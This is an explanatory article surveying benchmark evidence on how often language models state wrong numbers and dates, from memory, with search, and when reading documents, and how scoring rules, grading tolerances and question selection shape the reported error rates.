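After the first stage of training, developers train a model further on sample conversations and feedback, which could teach it to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models, work against this. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right then has an expected score of p, which is always above zero. If a wrong answer costs L points, the expected score is

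p − (1 − p) × L

and guessing pays only if p is greater than L/(1 + L).

| Answer | No penalty | L = 1 | L = 3 | L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random birthday (p = 1/365) | 0.003 | −0.99 | −2.99 | −8.97 |
| 60% chance of being right | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 95% chance of being right | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, which scores replies to real users out of ten. Even there, an admission of ignorance might score lower (3 or 4) than a fair answer with factual errors (5 or 6).

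Penalizing wrong answers can change which model ranks higher. Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, the larger test from which Haas and colleagues selected their questions. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and declined to answer the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone, but with a penalty of one point per error, it would score −56 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini would score −5.

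Rough answers can also score nothing. Haas and colleagues give their grader, a language model, a sample question about how many citations a well-known paper has. The reference answer is 120k, and anything from 118k to 122k is acceptable. "120,314" is correct and "100k" is incorrect, but "around 100k" and "more than 50k" count as not attempted, because they neither confirm nor contradict the reference. A reader might find "around 100k" useful, but it adds no more to the accuracy score than "I don't know", while an exact guess has a chance of scoring a point.

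A rounded answer passes only if it falls within the accepted range, which is often narrow. For the number of UN Volunteers in 2019, the reference answer is 8,282 and the accepted range is 8,199 to 8,365, so 8,300 passes but 8,000 fails. Questions that ask for a day, month and year have no such range. If the question asks for the painter Mohammed Racim's full date of birth, which is June 24, 1896, an answer of "1896" leaves out the day and month.

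Haas and colleagues' main score does discourage wild guesses, though. It is the harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays close to the lower value, of the share of all questions answered correctly (C) and the share correct among those attempted. If A is the share attempted, the score works out as

F = 2C / (1 + A)

One more guess raises F only if its chance of being right is above F/2. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model in their tests, had an F of 55.6%, so its threshold was about 28%. Guessing a birthday at random would lower its score, but giving a date with a one-in-three chance of being right would raise it. Writing "around 100k" instead of "100k" also helps somewhat under this score, because it avoids a wrong answer.

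The evidence that grading causes exact guesses is indirect. OpenAI concedes that evaluations do not produce hallucinations by themselves, but affect them because developers choose data, methods and finished models by their scores. That is plausible, but Kalai and colleagues did not test it in either of their two papers by training the same model under different scoring rules. Some developers also release cautious models even though caution lowers accuracy. For example, Claude Opus 4 attempted only about a third of Haas and colleagues' questions.

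### Familiar names, unfamiliar dates

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer questions by default. Features that respond to well-known names, such as Michael Jordan, suppress this default.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found a similar signal in Google's small Gemma 2 models. They asked about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and labelled a name "known" if the model got at least two facts about it right and "unknown" if it got them all wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that represents a hidden state as a combination of a few directions out of many thousands. One direction was active almost only on known names and another almost only on unknown ones. "Michael Jordan" activated the "known" direction, and the misspelling "Michael Joordan" activated the "unknown" one. The two directions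 also separated the question "When was the player LeBron James born?" from the same question about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist.

Ferrando and colleagues showed that these directions affect what the model does. When they strengthened the "unknown" direction, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma declined to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names. When they removed that direction from the model's parameters, it declined far fewer. The unmodified model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, but it made up an answer when they strengthened the "known" direction. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

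A model can recognise a name without being able to give the dates that go with it. Ferrando and colleagues count a player as known if the model gets two facts about him right, even if it can't give his date of birth. These models also read from left to right, so the hidden state at a name can reflect only the text up to that point. In "How many people visited Edinburgh Castle in 2018?", the signal that the castle is familiar appears before the model reaches "2018", so it can't depend on whether the model has learned that year's count.

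Lindsey and colleagues illustrate a misfire with Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher whose name can be familiar enough to switch off the model's default refusal even when it lacks the facts to answer. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* describes a similar mismatch in Arabic, where the model confidently put the Eiffel Tower in Dubai and steering still worked on this false belief. Exact figures about famous people and places are therefore a risk, because the figure may be obscure even when the name is familiar.

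A later check, at the tokens just before the answer, can draw on the whole question. Ferrando and colleagues found a direction in the model's activations there whose value tended to differ between right and wrong answers. Given one right answer and one wrong one, it would rank them correctly about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But the model had answered all of those questions anyway. *Abstention geometry* offers three possible reasons for such a gap between internal signal and behaviour, including that training on human feedback may favour any answer over none, and that training text contains few examples of people saying "I don't know".

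### Rewarding "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues don't think hallucinations are inevitable. A program that used a fixed list of answers and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. Developers already train models to decline to answer some questions. As Ferrando and colleagues note, Google reported that training Gemma 2 on examples of refusals improved its factual accuracy, and Meta has described similar training for Llama 3.1. Vempala (2025), in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed giving one point for a correct answer, none for expressing uncertainty and a negative score for an error.

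In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple safeguard on four of the best models then available, to see how scoring affects the case for using it. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with safeguard | Score at L = 1 | Score at L = 1 with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
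| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The safeguard lowered every model's accuracy and raised every model's score with a penalty. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

Kalai and colleagues then added the scoring rule to each question so that the models could take it into account. The models abstained more as the penalty for errors rose, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so each would have done better by answering "I don't know" to every question.

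GPT-5-mini abstained less when the rule required it to guess. Its correct answers rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, and its wrong answers rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. Only about 9% of the additional answers were correct, so most of its earlier abstentions had been sensible.

Outside a test, people rarely say how serious a mistake would be, so the model has to estimate that itself. InfoQ's *OpenAI Study Investigates the Causes of LLM Hallucinations and Potential Solutions* (2025) points out that researchers also disagree about what a hallucination is. Kalai and colleagues count only false statements, so they would not count a lucky guess at a birthday as an error, even though the model had no basis for the date.

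A scoring scheme that recognises only correct answers, errors and abstentions also gives no separate credit for a coarser answer. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this limit and contrast an overconfident "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn". If a test required Harnby's exact population and deducted a full point for an error, the invented model's best choice would be "I don't know", even though it could say "between 48,000 and 49,000" with 88% confidence.

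## How often are numbers and dates wrong when a model answers from memory?

In December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a large test of what models can answer from memory. It answered 79% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 67, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It must therefore have got about 12% wrong, and it declined or only partly answered the remaining 9%.

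Artificial Analysis is a company that compares AI models. For the first version of the test, described in *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-5 write 6,000 questions from authoritative sources in six fields, including law, health and business. The models had no search tools and were told to admit it if they did not know an answer, because that was better than getting it wrong. If the newer version keeps this instruction, Fable gave its wrong answers despite it.

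Every question has a short, exact answer, such as a date, a name, a number or a place. Jackson and colleagues don't break down the questions or the results by answer type, so Fable's 12% covers names and places as well as numbers and dates. Anyone could sort the 600 questions they released by answer type, but Jackson and colleagues warn that this set is too small to give reliable results even for a single field.

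### Two error rates from one result

Fable's result yields two very different error rates, and it is easy to quote the wrong one. The rate that matters to somebody deciding whether to believe a date or percentage from the model is the share of its answers that were wrong. Out of every 100 questions, Fable answered 79 correctly and 12 incorrectly. If it left the other 9 unanswered, 12 of its 91 answers were wrong, or about 13%. If those 9 were all partly correct answers, the share was 12%.

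Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, which leaves out the correct answers:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly correct + declined)

When Fable fails to give a right answer, it gives a wrong one about 57% of the time (12/21). Reading this as the share of all its answers that are false would overstate the problem more than fourfold. The figure is also imprecise because the published scores are whole numbers, and the unrounded ones could put the rate anywhere from 51% to 63%.

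Models can rank in opposite orders on the two rates. The table shows the same calculation for four models from the 2025 paper, with partly correct answers counted as declined.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, share of all questions | Error rate when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (v1.1) | 79% | 57% | 12% | 13% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 49% | 31% | 46% |
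| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 50% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 58% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku had by far the lowest hallucination rate of the five models but the highest error rate when it answered. Although it declined most of the questions it could not answer correctly, it could answer so few correctly that more than half of the answers it gave were wrong.

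In December 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. If a is a model's accuracy and h its hallucination rate, both as fractions, its error rate when answering is

h(1 − a) / (a + h(1 − a))

With h at 0.04, a model that gets half the questions right is wrong in about 4% of the answers it gives, while one that gets only a tenth right is wrong in about 26%. Carbon's answers are therefore wrong less often than Fable's unless Carbon's accuracy is below about 21%. A low hallucination rate alone is weak evidence of knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, whose name suggests it has only 1.7 billion parameters, had the third-lowest rate, 8%. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero, and Jackson and colleagues admit that its net score of zero would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they tested.

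The best accuracy on this test rose from 39% in November 2025 to 79% a year later. For version 1.1, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, and most models score lower on it, so the real improvement is probably larger.

### What counts as a wrong number

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions from OpenAI. Nearly half of the answers are dates (32.8%) or numbers (15.3%), while people's names account for 24.1% and places for 9.9%. To answer one of the date questions, a model must give the day, month and year in which Carrie Underwood's album *Cry Pretty* was certified gold.

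SimpleQA includes a question only if two people independently reached the same answer. Wei and colleagues had a third person answer 1,000 of the questions, and estimated from the disagreements that about 3% of the test was faulty. Some of the faults concern dates. Reputable websites disagree, for example, about when Richard Nixon retired from the US Naval Reserve. A few of the dates marked wrong in any SimpleQA result are probably disputed in the same way.

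SimpleQA's mix of questions is also odd. Haas and colleagues counted 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, about one in twelve of the date questions. A model's score on dates therefore depends partly on how accurately it answers questions about Colombian local history. For SimpleQA Verified, the 1,000-question version that includes the Edinburgh Castle question, they removed near-duplicates and checked the answers against several sources.

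In place of Wei and colleagues' last-significant-figure rule, they set a tolerance for each numeric question according to the kind of number.

| Kind of number | Tolerance | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Counts up to 50, and values that are exact by nature | Exact match | 89 (44%) |
| Medium-sized quantities, generally 51 to 10,000 | About ±1% | 84 (42%) |
| Very large quantities, generally above 10,000 | About ±5% | 12 (6%) |
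| Codes, identifiers and faulty values | None set | 16 (8%) |

These tolerances determine which errors are counted. The basketball player Matija Radović appeared in 25 games for Hofstra in the 2017–18 season, and an answer of 24 is marked wrong. An answer that misses the castle's visitor count by 100,000 is marked correct, even though its percentage error is larger than that of many answers marked wrong elsewhere in the test. The same model would therefore have a lower error rate on a test with more large numbers.

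A percentage tolerance makes no sense for some figures. One per cent of the year 1961 is almost 20 years, which is useless for checking a birth date. For the longitude of Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, 1% would be about a third of a degree, or 36 kilometres. Haas and colleagues accept only answers from 33.7586 to 33.8022 degrees, a range less than 5 kilometres wide.

The new rule is sometimes stricter. If the reference answer was 120,000 citations, Wei and colleagues' instructions accepted both 115,000 and 124,000, because each rounds to 120,000 at two significant figures. Haas and colleagues' narrower range excludes both. Overall, though, adding the ranges raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's main score from 56.5% to 58.4% on the 1,073 questions then in the set. Since that model answers almost everything, the rise corresponds to about 20 questions, or roughly a tenth of the numeric ones. Whether those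 answers were marked right or wrong may have depended only on the grader's instructions.

A tolerance can also hide a false statement. The reference answer for the length of a 1989 South African cycle race is 105 kilometres. One model replied that the organisers had shortened the race to 103 kilometres because of extreme heat. The number falls just inside the accepted range, and the grader ignores the explanation unless it contradicts the reference.

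AA-Omniscience uses the older rule about the last significant figure, but its instructions apply it inconsistently. They count "100.2 million" as correct when the reference is "100 million", but "28.1 million" as only partly correct when the reference is "28 million", because it gives more detail than the question requires. Neither answer counts as wrong, so the inconsistency hardly affects the error rates above. Version numbers and other identifiers must match exactly.

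None of these tests shows how far off the wrong figures were. A birth date that is wrong by a day counts as one error, the same as one that is wrong by a century.

### Scores since 2024

In the first SimpleQA results, from 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 38.2% of the questions correctly and 60.8% incorrectly, and declined to answer 1%. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined about a third, but more than half of the answers it gave were wrong.

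Google DeepMind (2025) reported accuracy on SimpleQA Verified of 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 72.1% for its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Those figures date from December 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro is now a generation behind the Gemini 4 models. The 72.1% is not comparable with some other published scores. Epoch AI, a research institute, gives models the same questions with a prompt that describes the test as a guessing game with no penalty for wrong answers. Cautious models will guess more under that prompt, as GPT-5-mini did when the scoring rule required it.

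*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) is a test closer to everyday use. Its "Parametric" part has 2,104 questions on subjects that many people look up, all with answers in Wikipedia. One question is about the boiling point of triphosgene, a chemical, and the accepted answer is 203 to 206 °C.

| Test | Model | Accuracy | Error rate when answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, 2024 | GPT-4o | 38% | 61% |
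| SimpleQA, 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29% | 56% |
| SimpleQA Verified, 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% | 44% |
| SimpleQA Verified, 2025 | GPT-5 | 51% | 46% |
| SimpleQA Verified, 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 19% | 46% |
| FACTS Parametric, December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 76% | 22% |
| FACTS Parametric, December 2025 | Claude 4.5 Opus | 31% | 65% |

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 are another example of why overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether a given answer is right. GPT-5 answered more than two and a half times as many questions correctly as Claude Opus 4, but when either model gave an answer, it was wrong about 46% of the time.

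All of these rates are higher than a typical user would see, because the researchers chose hard questions. A question entered SimpleQA only if at least one of four OpenAI models got it wrong. Cheng and colleagues kept only questions that five open models had all failed. In the last step of building SimpleQA Verified, Haas and colleagues discarded 73 questions that three leading models had all answered correctly. This step alone lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's main score from 58.4% to 55.6%.

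Selecting questions this way is useful for comparing models, since a question that every model gets right can't separate them. But it means the chance of error should be lower than 13% when a user asks when the Second World War ended. It may be higher than 46% when someone asks for the founding date of a small town.

A model that gives a wrong answer may still have learned the fact. Calderon and Yona (2026), in *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, found that leading models encode nearly all of the tested facts but fail to recall many of them. They studied facts in general, so their result doesn't settle whether a model that gets the last digits of a visitor count wrong has the right ones stored, but it makes this more plausible for current models.

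### Are figures worse than names?

*FactNet* (Shen, Lai and colleagues, 2026) offers the most direct test of the common assumption that models are especially bad with figures. It drew 2,000 facts from Wikidata, 500 of each of four types, and turned them into questions such as "When was Albert Einstein born?", which the models answered without consulting documents. GPT-4o's results for facts in English were as follows.

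| Type of fact | Wrong | Correct | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates and periods | 34.2% | 63.4% | 2.4% |
| People and organisations | 31.7% | 65.8% | 2.5% |
| Measurements | 16.5% | 80.9% | 2.6% |
| Locations | 12.8% | 84.8% | 2.4% |

Dates had the worst results, but they were only 2.5 percentage points worse than those for facts about people. That gap is well within the margin of error, which would be about 6 points even if all 500 facts of each type were in English. Shen and colleagues do not say how many were. Chance could hardly explain the 17.7-point gap between dates and measurements, even with only 150 questions of each type.

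GPT-4o got dates wrong about as often as it got people and organisations wrong, but it got measurements wrong only half as often. On this evidence, dates and measurements should not be grouped together as "figures". The lower error rate for measurements is a little surprising, since a population or a height can take far more values than the name of a country. The grading may partly explain it. Shen and colleagues convert units and date formats before comparing answers, but they do not state how close a measurement has to be to count as correct.

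Models may also seem worse at dates than they are because a full date combines several facts. If a model had a 90% chance of getting each of the day, month and year right, independently of the others, it would get the whole date right only 73% of the time. A person's name rarely combines separate facts in this way, and SimpleQA's graders accept a first name alone if the rest is obvious from the question.

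The choice of subjects affected the error rate at least as much as the type of answer did. Across all four types, GPT-4o was wrong on 22.4% of the facts from the best-covered languages and 44.1% of those from the least-covered ones. That difference is as large as the one between dates and locations. Since Shen and colleagues built the questions from English labels, the increase is probably due more to obscure subjects than to poor command of the languages. The same model got 60.8% of SimpleQA wrong, nearly three times its rate on the English facts here, because Wei and colleagues had looked for questions that it and similar models would fail.

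This makes it hard to interpret a comparison between dates and names unless the questions are about equally well-known subjects. If a set of facts paired dates with minor footballers and locations with large cities, dates would look harder than they are because the footballers are less well known. Shen and colleagues balanced the number of facts of each type, but they do not report matching the types by how well known their subjects are.

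In 28% of the errors, the model gave a different date, such as the year someone died instead of the year of birth. In 24% it gave a wrong value in the right unit, and in 34% it confused related people, places or organisations. A model that gives a death date in place of a birth date may have recalled a real date and attached it to the wrong event, rather than inventing the digits. A search for that date would then turn up pages that seem to support it.

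In *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025) checked 400 real chatbot conversations, each with two questions and two answers, and found hallucinations in 31.4% of the 800 answers. The rate was much higher for the topic "Dates, Time & Calendar Info", at 60%, the same as for mathematics and nearly twice the 32% for geography and world affairs.

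That 60% is very weak evidence of how often models get dates wrong from memory today. The conversations took place between April and August 2023, and nearly half of them were with Vicuna-13B, a small open model that is long outdated. Ren and colleagues don't report how many conversations covered each of the 24 topics, but an even split would be about 17 per topic. If 10 of 17 went wrong, the true rate could plausibly be anything from about 35% to 80%.

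The study's definition of a hallucination also covers more than false facts. Of the 251 faulty answers, 85 conflicted with the user's request, for example by describing a drug when the user had asked how to make it. Calendar questions often require working out an interval or a day of the week, which tests calculation more than memory. Unlike the benchmarks, though, the study uses questions that real users asked without trying to make a model fail.

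In a third study, *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026) of the Japanese newspaper publisher Nikkei examined 375 wrong answers to questions with numeric answers in HaluEval, an older collection of hallucinations. Most of the wrong numbers had as many digits as the right ones.

This is consistent with a model getting the scale of a number right and the details wrong, but the evidence is weaker than it seems. HaluEval instructed ChatGPT to write answers that were false but plausible, so the wrong numbers may differ from those it produces when asked for correct answers. Having the same number of digits is also a loose test. The numbers 1,000 and 9,999 pass it, and so does almost any pair of years from the past millennium.

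Iwamoto and colleagues also went through 234 corrections that Nikkei printed between 2020 and 2023. They classed 79 of the errors as numerical. In 15 of those, the journalist had written the wrong number of digits, such as 2 tons instead of 20,000, and another 11 had the wrong unit or period, such as a price per barrel instead of per gallon. They found almost no errors of these kinds in the HaluEval answers or in another 245 hallucinations from a Japanese test. An editor who is used to catching misplaced zeros may therefore miss a model's typical mistake, because the number looks about the right size.

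A model can also get a name right and a number wrong in the same answer. In *HalluTruthQA-4K*, Bekhouche, Bouchekif and colleagues (2026) asked a small Arabic-language model which chapter of the Quran has two verses at which worshippers prostrate themselves. The model correctly named Surat al-Hajj but gave the verses as 18 and 29 instead of 18 and 77. A reader who knew the chapter but not the verse numbers might well trust the numbers because the name was correct.

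The corpus has 4,000 answers from that model, and 44.7% of them contain at least one error. It has separate labels for wrong dates, wrong numbers and wrong names, but Bekhouche and colleagues do not report how common each label is. Those counts would show only what share of errors involve dates. Measuring how often dates are wrong would also require counting the correct ones. Errors were least common in history, at 35.3%, though history depends heavily on dates, and most common in questions about Islam, at 49.7%.

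A fair test would ask for different kinds of facts about the same people and places, such as where and when someone was born, and would report results for years and full dates separately. It would also need to label each answer's type correctly. One of Cheng and colleagues' examples lists a boxer's record, "59 wins, 9 losses, and 2 draws", under the answer type "Person". There seems to be no such study of the leading models of late 2026, so it is unknown whether Claude Fable 5.2's error rate, about 13% overall, is higher or lower for dates and numbers than for names.

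## Are figures safe when the model searches or reads a document?

Search makes exact figures much more reliable. Haas and colleagues found that the best model they tested on SimpleQA Verified got only 55% of the questions right from memory. They report near-perfect performance when models can use tools, but they don't give a score or name the models.

A model can copy the digits instead of reconstructing them when a source such as ALVA's table is in its context, so it no longer matters whether it learned the exact figure in training or only the approximate size.

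The test suits search unusually well, though. While building it, Haas and colleagues compared the reference pages with answers from models that could search, and dropped 44 numeric questions whose sources differed from the reference answer by more than 5%. A model that searches for the remaining answers will therefore rarely find conflicting numbers, which are common on the open web.

Google's AI Overviews, the widely used AI-written summaries in its search results, did less well. The New York Times asked the startup Oumi to test them on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. The summaries answered 85% correctly in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google upgraded the underlying model to Gemini 3. Gemini 3 Pro had answered 71% of SimpleQA correctly without search, so search probably removed about two thirds of the failures. About 3% of the test's questions are faulty, which may explain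 some of the remaining 9%.

A link beside a figure doesn't prove that the figure came from the linked page. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, the linked pages did not fully support 37% of the correct answers in the first round and 56% in the second. The model may have found those answers on another page or recalled them from training.

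The benefit also depends on the tool. *FinRetrieval* (Kim and Huang, 2026) asked models for 500 exact company figures, first with web search alone and then with a financial database added.

| Model | Web search only | With the database |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 19.8% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.8% | 89.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.2% | 90.6% |

With web search, Claude often gave up without answering, partly because its search tool returned short excerpts while the other models could open whole pages. Its low score therefore does not mean that 80% of the numbers it gave were wrong. The last column is more worrying, because the models still failed on about one in ten questions even with the database from which Kim and Huang seem to have drawn them. Kim and Huang both work for Daloopa, the company that supplies the data, so they have an interest in showing that it helps.

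### Copying the wrong digits

Models miscopy figures most easily when the digits are hard to read. *TreasuryQA Bench* (Tambi, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten AI agents, models that use software tools to complete a task. Each agent had to search 1,435 scanned US Treasury publications, find the right table and reply with one exact figure. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 64.8% of its attempts, Gemini 4 Argon in 60.0%, and the weakest agent, GPT-5.6 Terra, in 16.7%. Many of Argon's failures were attempts that ran out of time. Of the numbers it gave, 17% were wrong, compared with 31% for Opus.

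Most failed attempts ended in a wrong number, and the most common cause was a misread digit. One question asked for the combined balance of the state unemployment accounts on June 30, 1945. The answer is $6,679,298,407.45, but the 8 is faint in the scan, and 16 of the 30 attempts gave $6,679,296,407.45. The error is $2,000, or about 0.00003%. Subtracting the table's withdrawals ($2,331,391,540.17) from its receipts ($9,010,689,947.62) gives the correct balance and exposes the error.

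This looks like the castle error, with the right scale and nearly all the right digits. But a misread digit can be anywhere in a number, and the same confusion of 6 and 8 in the first digit would have made the figure wrong by $2 billion. Repeating the question doesn't help much either. In 72 of the 700 agent-question pairs, the agent gave the same wrong number all three times.

Old scans are harder than most web pages, but poor image quality does not explain every failure. On the 26 questions with clear scans, the best agent succeeded only 73% of the time. Tambi and colleagues work for Veris AI, which built the test environment.

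They also found that automatic grading can miss such errors. A language model with the same answer keys accepted 32 wrong answers, most of them one digit off. Kim and Huang graded with a language model and did not estimate how often it accepted wrong answers, so their scores may be slightly too high.

### Figures that the source does not contain

A document may lack the figure the user wants. *LAVA* (2026), a paper on auditing financial documents, describes a record with an end date of 15 October 2011 and no start date. The software filled the gap with the payment date, 14 October. In another case, it invented an amount to make the arithmetic match the stated total. Adding up the column, which would expose the misread 8 in the Treasury table, would not expose this error.

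Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, found similar made-up details in answers about scientific papers. Scientists wrote questions about papers they had published, and a search system passed relevant sentences to a language model. Some answers contained invented performance figures and percentage differences. One cited page 13 of a 10-page article, and another cited table 19 of a paper with only 4 tables.

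The system labelled each sentence with its paper, section heading and an identifier, but not its page number. The model therefore probably had no page numbers to copy, and supplied them because references usually include them. Missing information cannot explain every numerical error, because some of the papers contained the right values. One answer gave differences of under 2% for one comparison and up to 16% for another, but the paper's differences ranged from 1% to 14%.

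The study catalogues types of error and does not measure how common they are. It also used Mixtral 8x7B, a small and now very old open model, so current systems probably invent figures less often. Still, the readers were experts on these papers, and only one of ten noticed invented citation details before the researchers handed out a checklist of errors, though several more did afterwards.

### Outdated versions

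An official figure copied exactly can still be wrong if the figure has since changed. Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026), in *Time Present and Time Past*, wrote 3,050 questions about 644 customs documents that the government of Bangladesh issued between 1969 and 2025. A new order may change a duty rate from a certain date, but the old rate remains the right answer for earlier dates.

The study tested nine models from memory, with search, and with the right documents already in the prompt. The table covers four of the eight tasks and gives the best score any model reached on each. The answers include dates and the names of regulations as well as rates.

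| Task | From memory | With search | With the right documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a value in one named document | 42% | 94% | 88% |
| Give the value in force on a stated date | 46% | 67% | 75% |
| Give the value in force some time after a stated date | 12% | 48% | 68% |
| Answer correctly despite a note giving a wrong version | 8% | 25% | 28% |

Models read a single document well but struggle to choose between versions of it. Averaged over all eight tasks, GPT-5.2 scored 35% from memory, 57% with search and 68% when given the right documents. The search software ranked passages by meaning, not by date, and two versions of a rule can mean nearly the same thing. Sobhani and colleagues acknowledge that a search tool that used dates might do better.

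The last row matters to anyone who pastes an old price list or regulation into a prompt, because the models usually followed the wrong version even when the prompt also contained the official text. The test documents mix Bangla and English and use two calendars, so scores on simpler English documents could well be higher.

### The wrong year, unit or group

A number can also match its source exactly but be the wrong one for the question. *FinVerify* (2026) gives the example of an agent that had to say whether Walmart or Tesla had the lower concentration ratio. The agent compared Walmart's figure for the 2025 financial year with Tesla's for 2024, so the comparison would be unsound even if both numbers were correct.

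This mistake is easy to make because companies' financial years differ. In one of Kim and Huang's sample questions, the model must find Apple's revenue for the third quarter of 2024. Apple's financial year ends in September, so that quarter ended in June, and a reader who assumed calendar quarters would look up the wrong one. Claude scored 5.6 percentage points higher on US companies than on others, which Kim and Huang attribute to differences in how companies name their financial years.

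Units cause similar trouble. *Symbolic Augmentation Closes a Canonical-Equivalence Blind Spot in Neural Fact-Checkers* (2026) uses the example of a compound that inhibits a protein at 12 nanomolar. If a summary gave 12 micromolar, every digit would be right but the concentration would be a thousand times too high. Automatic checkers can also make mistakes with units. The fact-checking model in that paper scored only 36.5% on a test of equivalent quantities, but 98.2% after the researchers trained it on such cases.

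### An audit of cardiology answers

Medical guidelines combine these risks because they contain many exact thresholds, apply them to particular groups of patients and change every few years. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, November 2026) reports an audit covering four guidelines from the European Society of Cardiology.

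GPT-5.4 first answered 160 questions from memory. A cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, then split each answer into separate claims and compared them with passages retrieved from the guidelines. If a passage contradicted a claim, GPT-5.4 rewrote it, up to three times. The researchers ran this process three times with each of four search setups.

The checking model flagged 606 claims in the original answers. Grouping repeats left 160 distinct claims. The researchers reviewed all 160 by hand, and a practising internist confirmed 59 as errors.

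| Type of error | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Numeric threshold | 25 | 42.4% |
| Strength or logic of a recommendation | 14 | 23.7% |
| Class of recommendation or level of evidence | 8 | 13.6% |
| Wrong group of patients | 6 | 10.2% |
| Invented reference to the guideline | 6 | 10.2% |

The 42.4% is the share of errors that involved a threshold, not the chance that a threshold was wrong. GPT-5.4 was also told to be specific about thresholds and not to hedge, which probably increased the number of exact figures it got wrong. It wrote the answers without seeing the guidelines, so it was recalling these figures from memory rather than miscopying them from a document.

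The audit is better evidence of how well such errors can be corrected using a source. Of the 59 wrong claims, 38 were fully corrected. But the checking model also flagged 75 distinct claims that agreed with the guidelines, and rewriting made 15 of those wrong. Another 8 flagged claims followed a different version of a guideline.

Masimov and colleagues report genuine errors in 1.7% of the final answers. This is almost certainly too low, because it counts only claims that the checking model still rejected. When the internist reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the model's verdicts, 5 were wrong. After weighting the sample, the researchers estimate that 3.2% of the 14,274 accepted claims were wrong, or about 450, with a plausible range of 0.7% to 6.7%. Two of the five wrong claims gave a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of the guideline's 170.

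### Misremembered and miscalculated figures

A calculated figure can be wrong because the model started with the wrong numbers or because it miscalculated. Suppose Harnby, the invented town with 48,261 inhabitants, covers 30 square kilometres. Its population density is 48,261 / 30, or about 1,609 people per square kilometre. If a model recalls the population as 50,000 and divides correctly, it gets 1,667, which is 3.6% too high, and a calculator would not fix the error. If it recalls the population correctly but writes 1,809, it has made an arithmetic error that a calculator would fix.

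*DRBENCHER* (Lee, Fernandez Astudillo and Florian, 2026) tests whether models can identify a place, company or other subject from clues, supply facts such as its population and area, and calculate an answer from them. The grader accepts answers within 2% of the correct value, except on history questions, which require an exact match. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, identified the subject 86% of the time but got only 20% of the answers right.

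Wrong facts accounted for 64% of its failures and genuine calculation errors for 15%. Across the six models, wrong facts accounted for 39–64% of failures and calculation errors for 0–20%. For some models, the written reasoning often did not show which step had gone wrong, so the true share of calculation errors could be higher.

Lee and colleagues designed the benchmark for agents that browse the web, but they list no search or code tools in their published test settings and describe the models as recalling the facts from memory. The 20% therefore does not measure how well models calculate with a source at hand. The questions were also unusually hard, because Lee and colleagues discarded any that an open model with a browser and Python could solve at least half the time.

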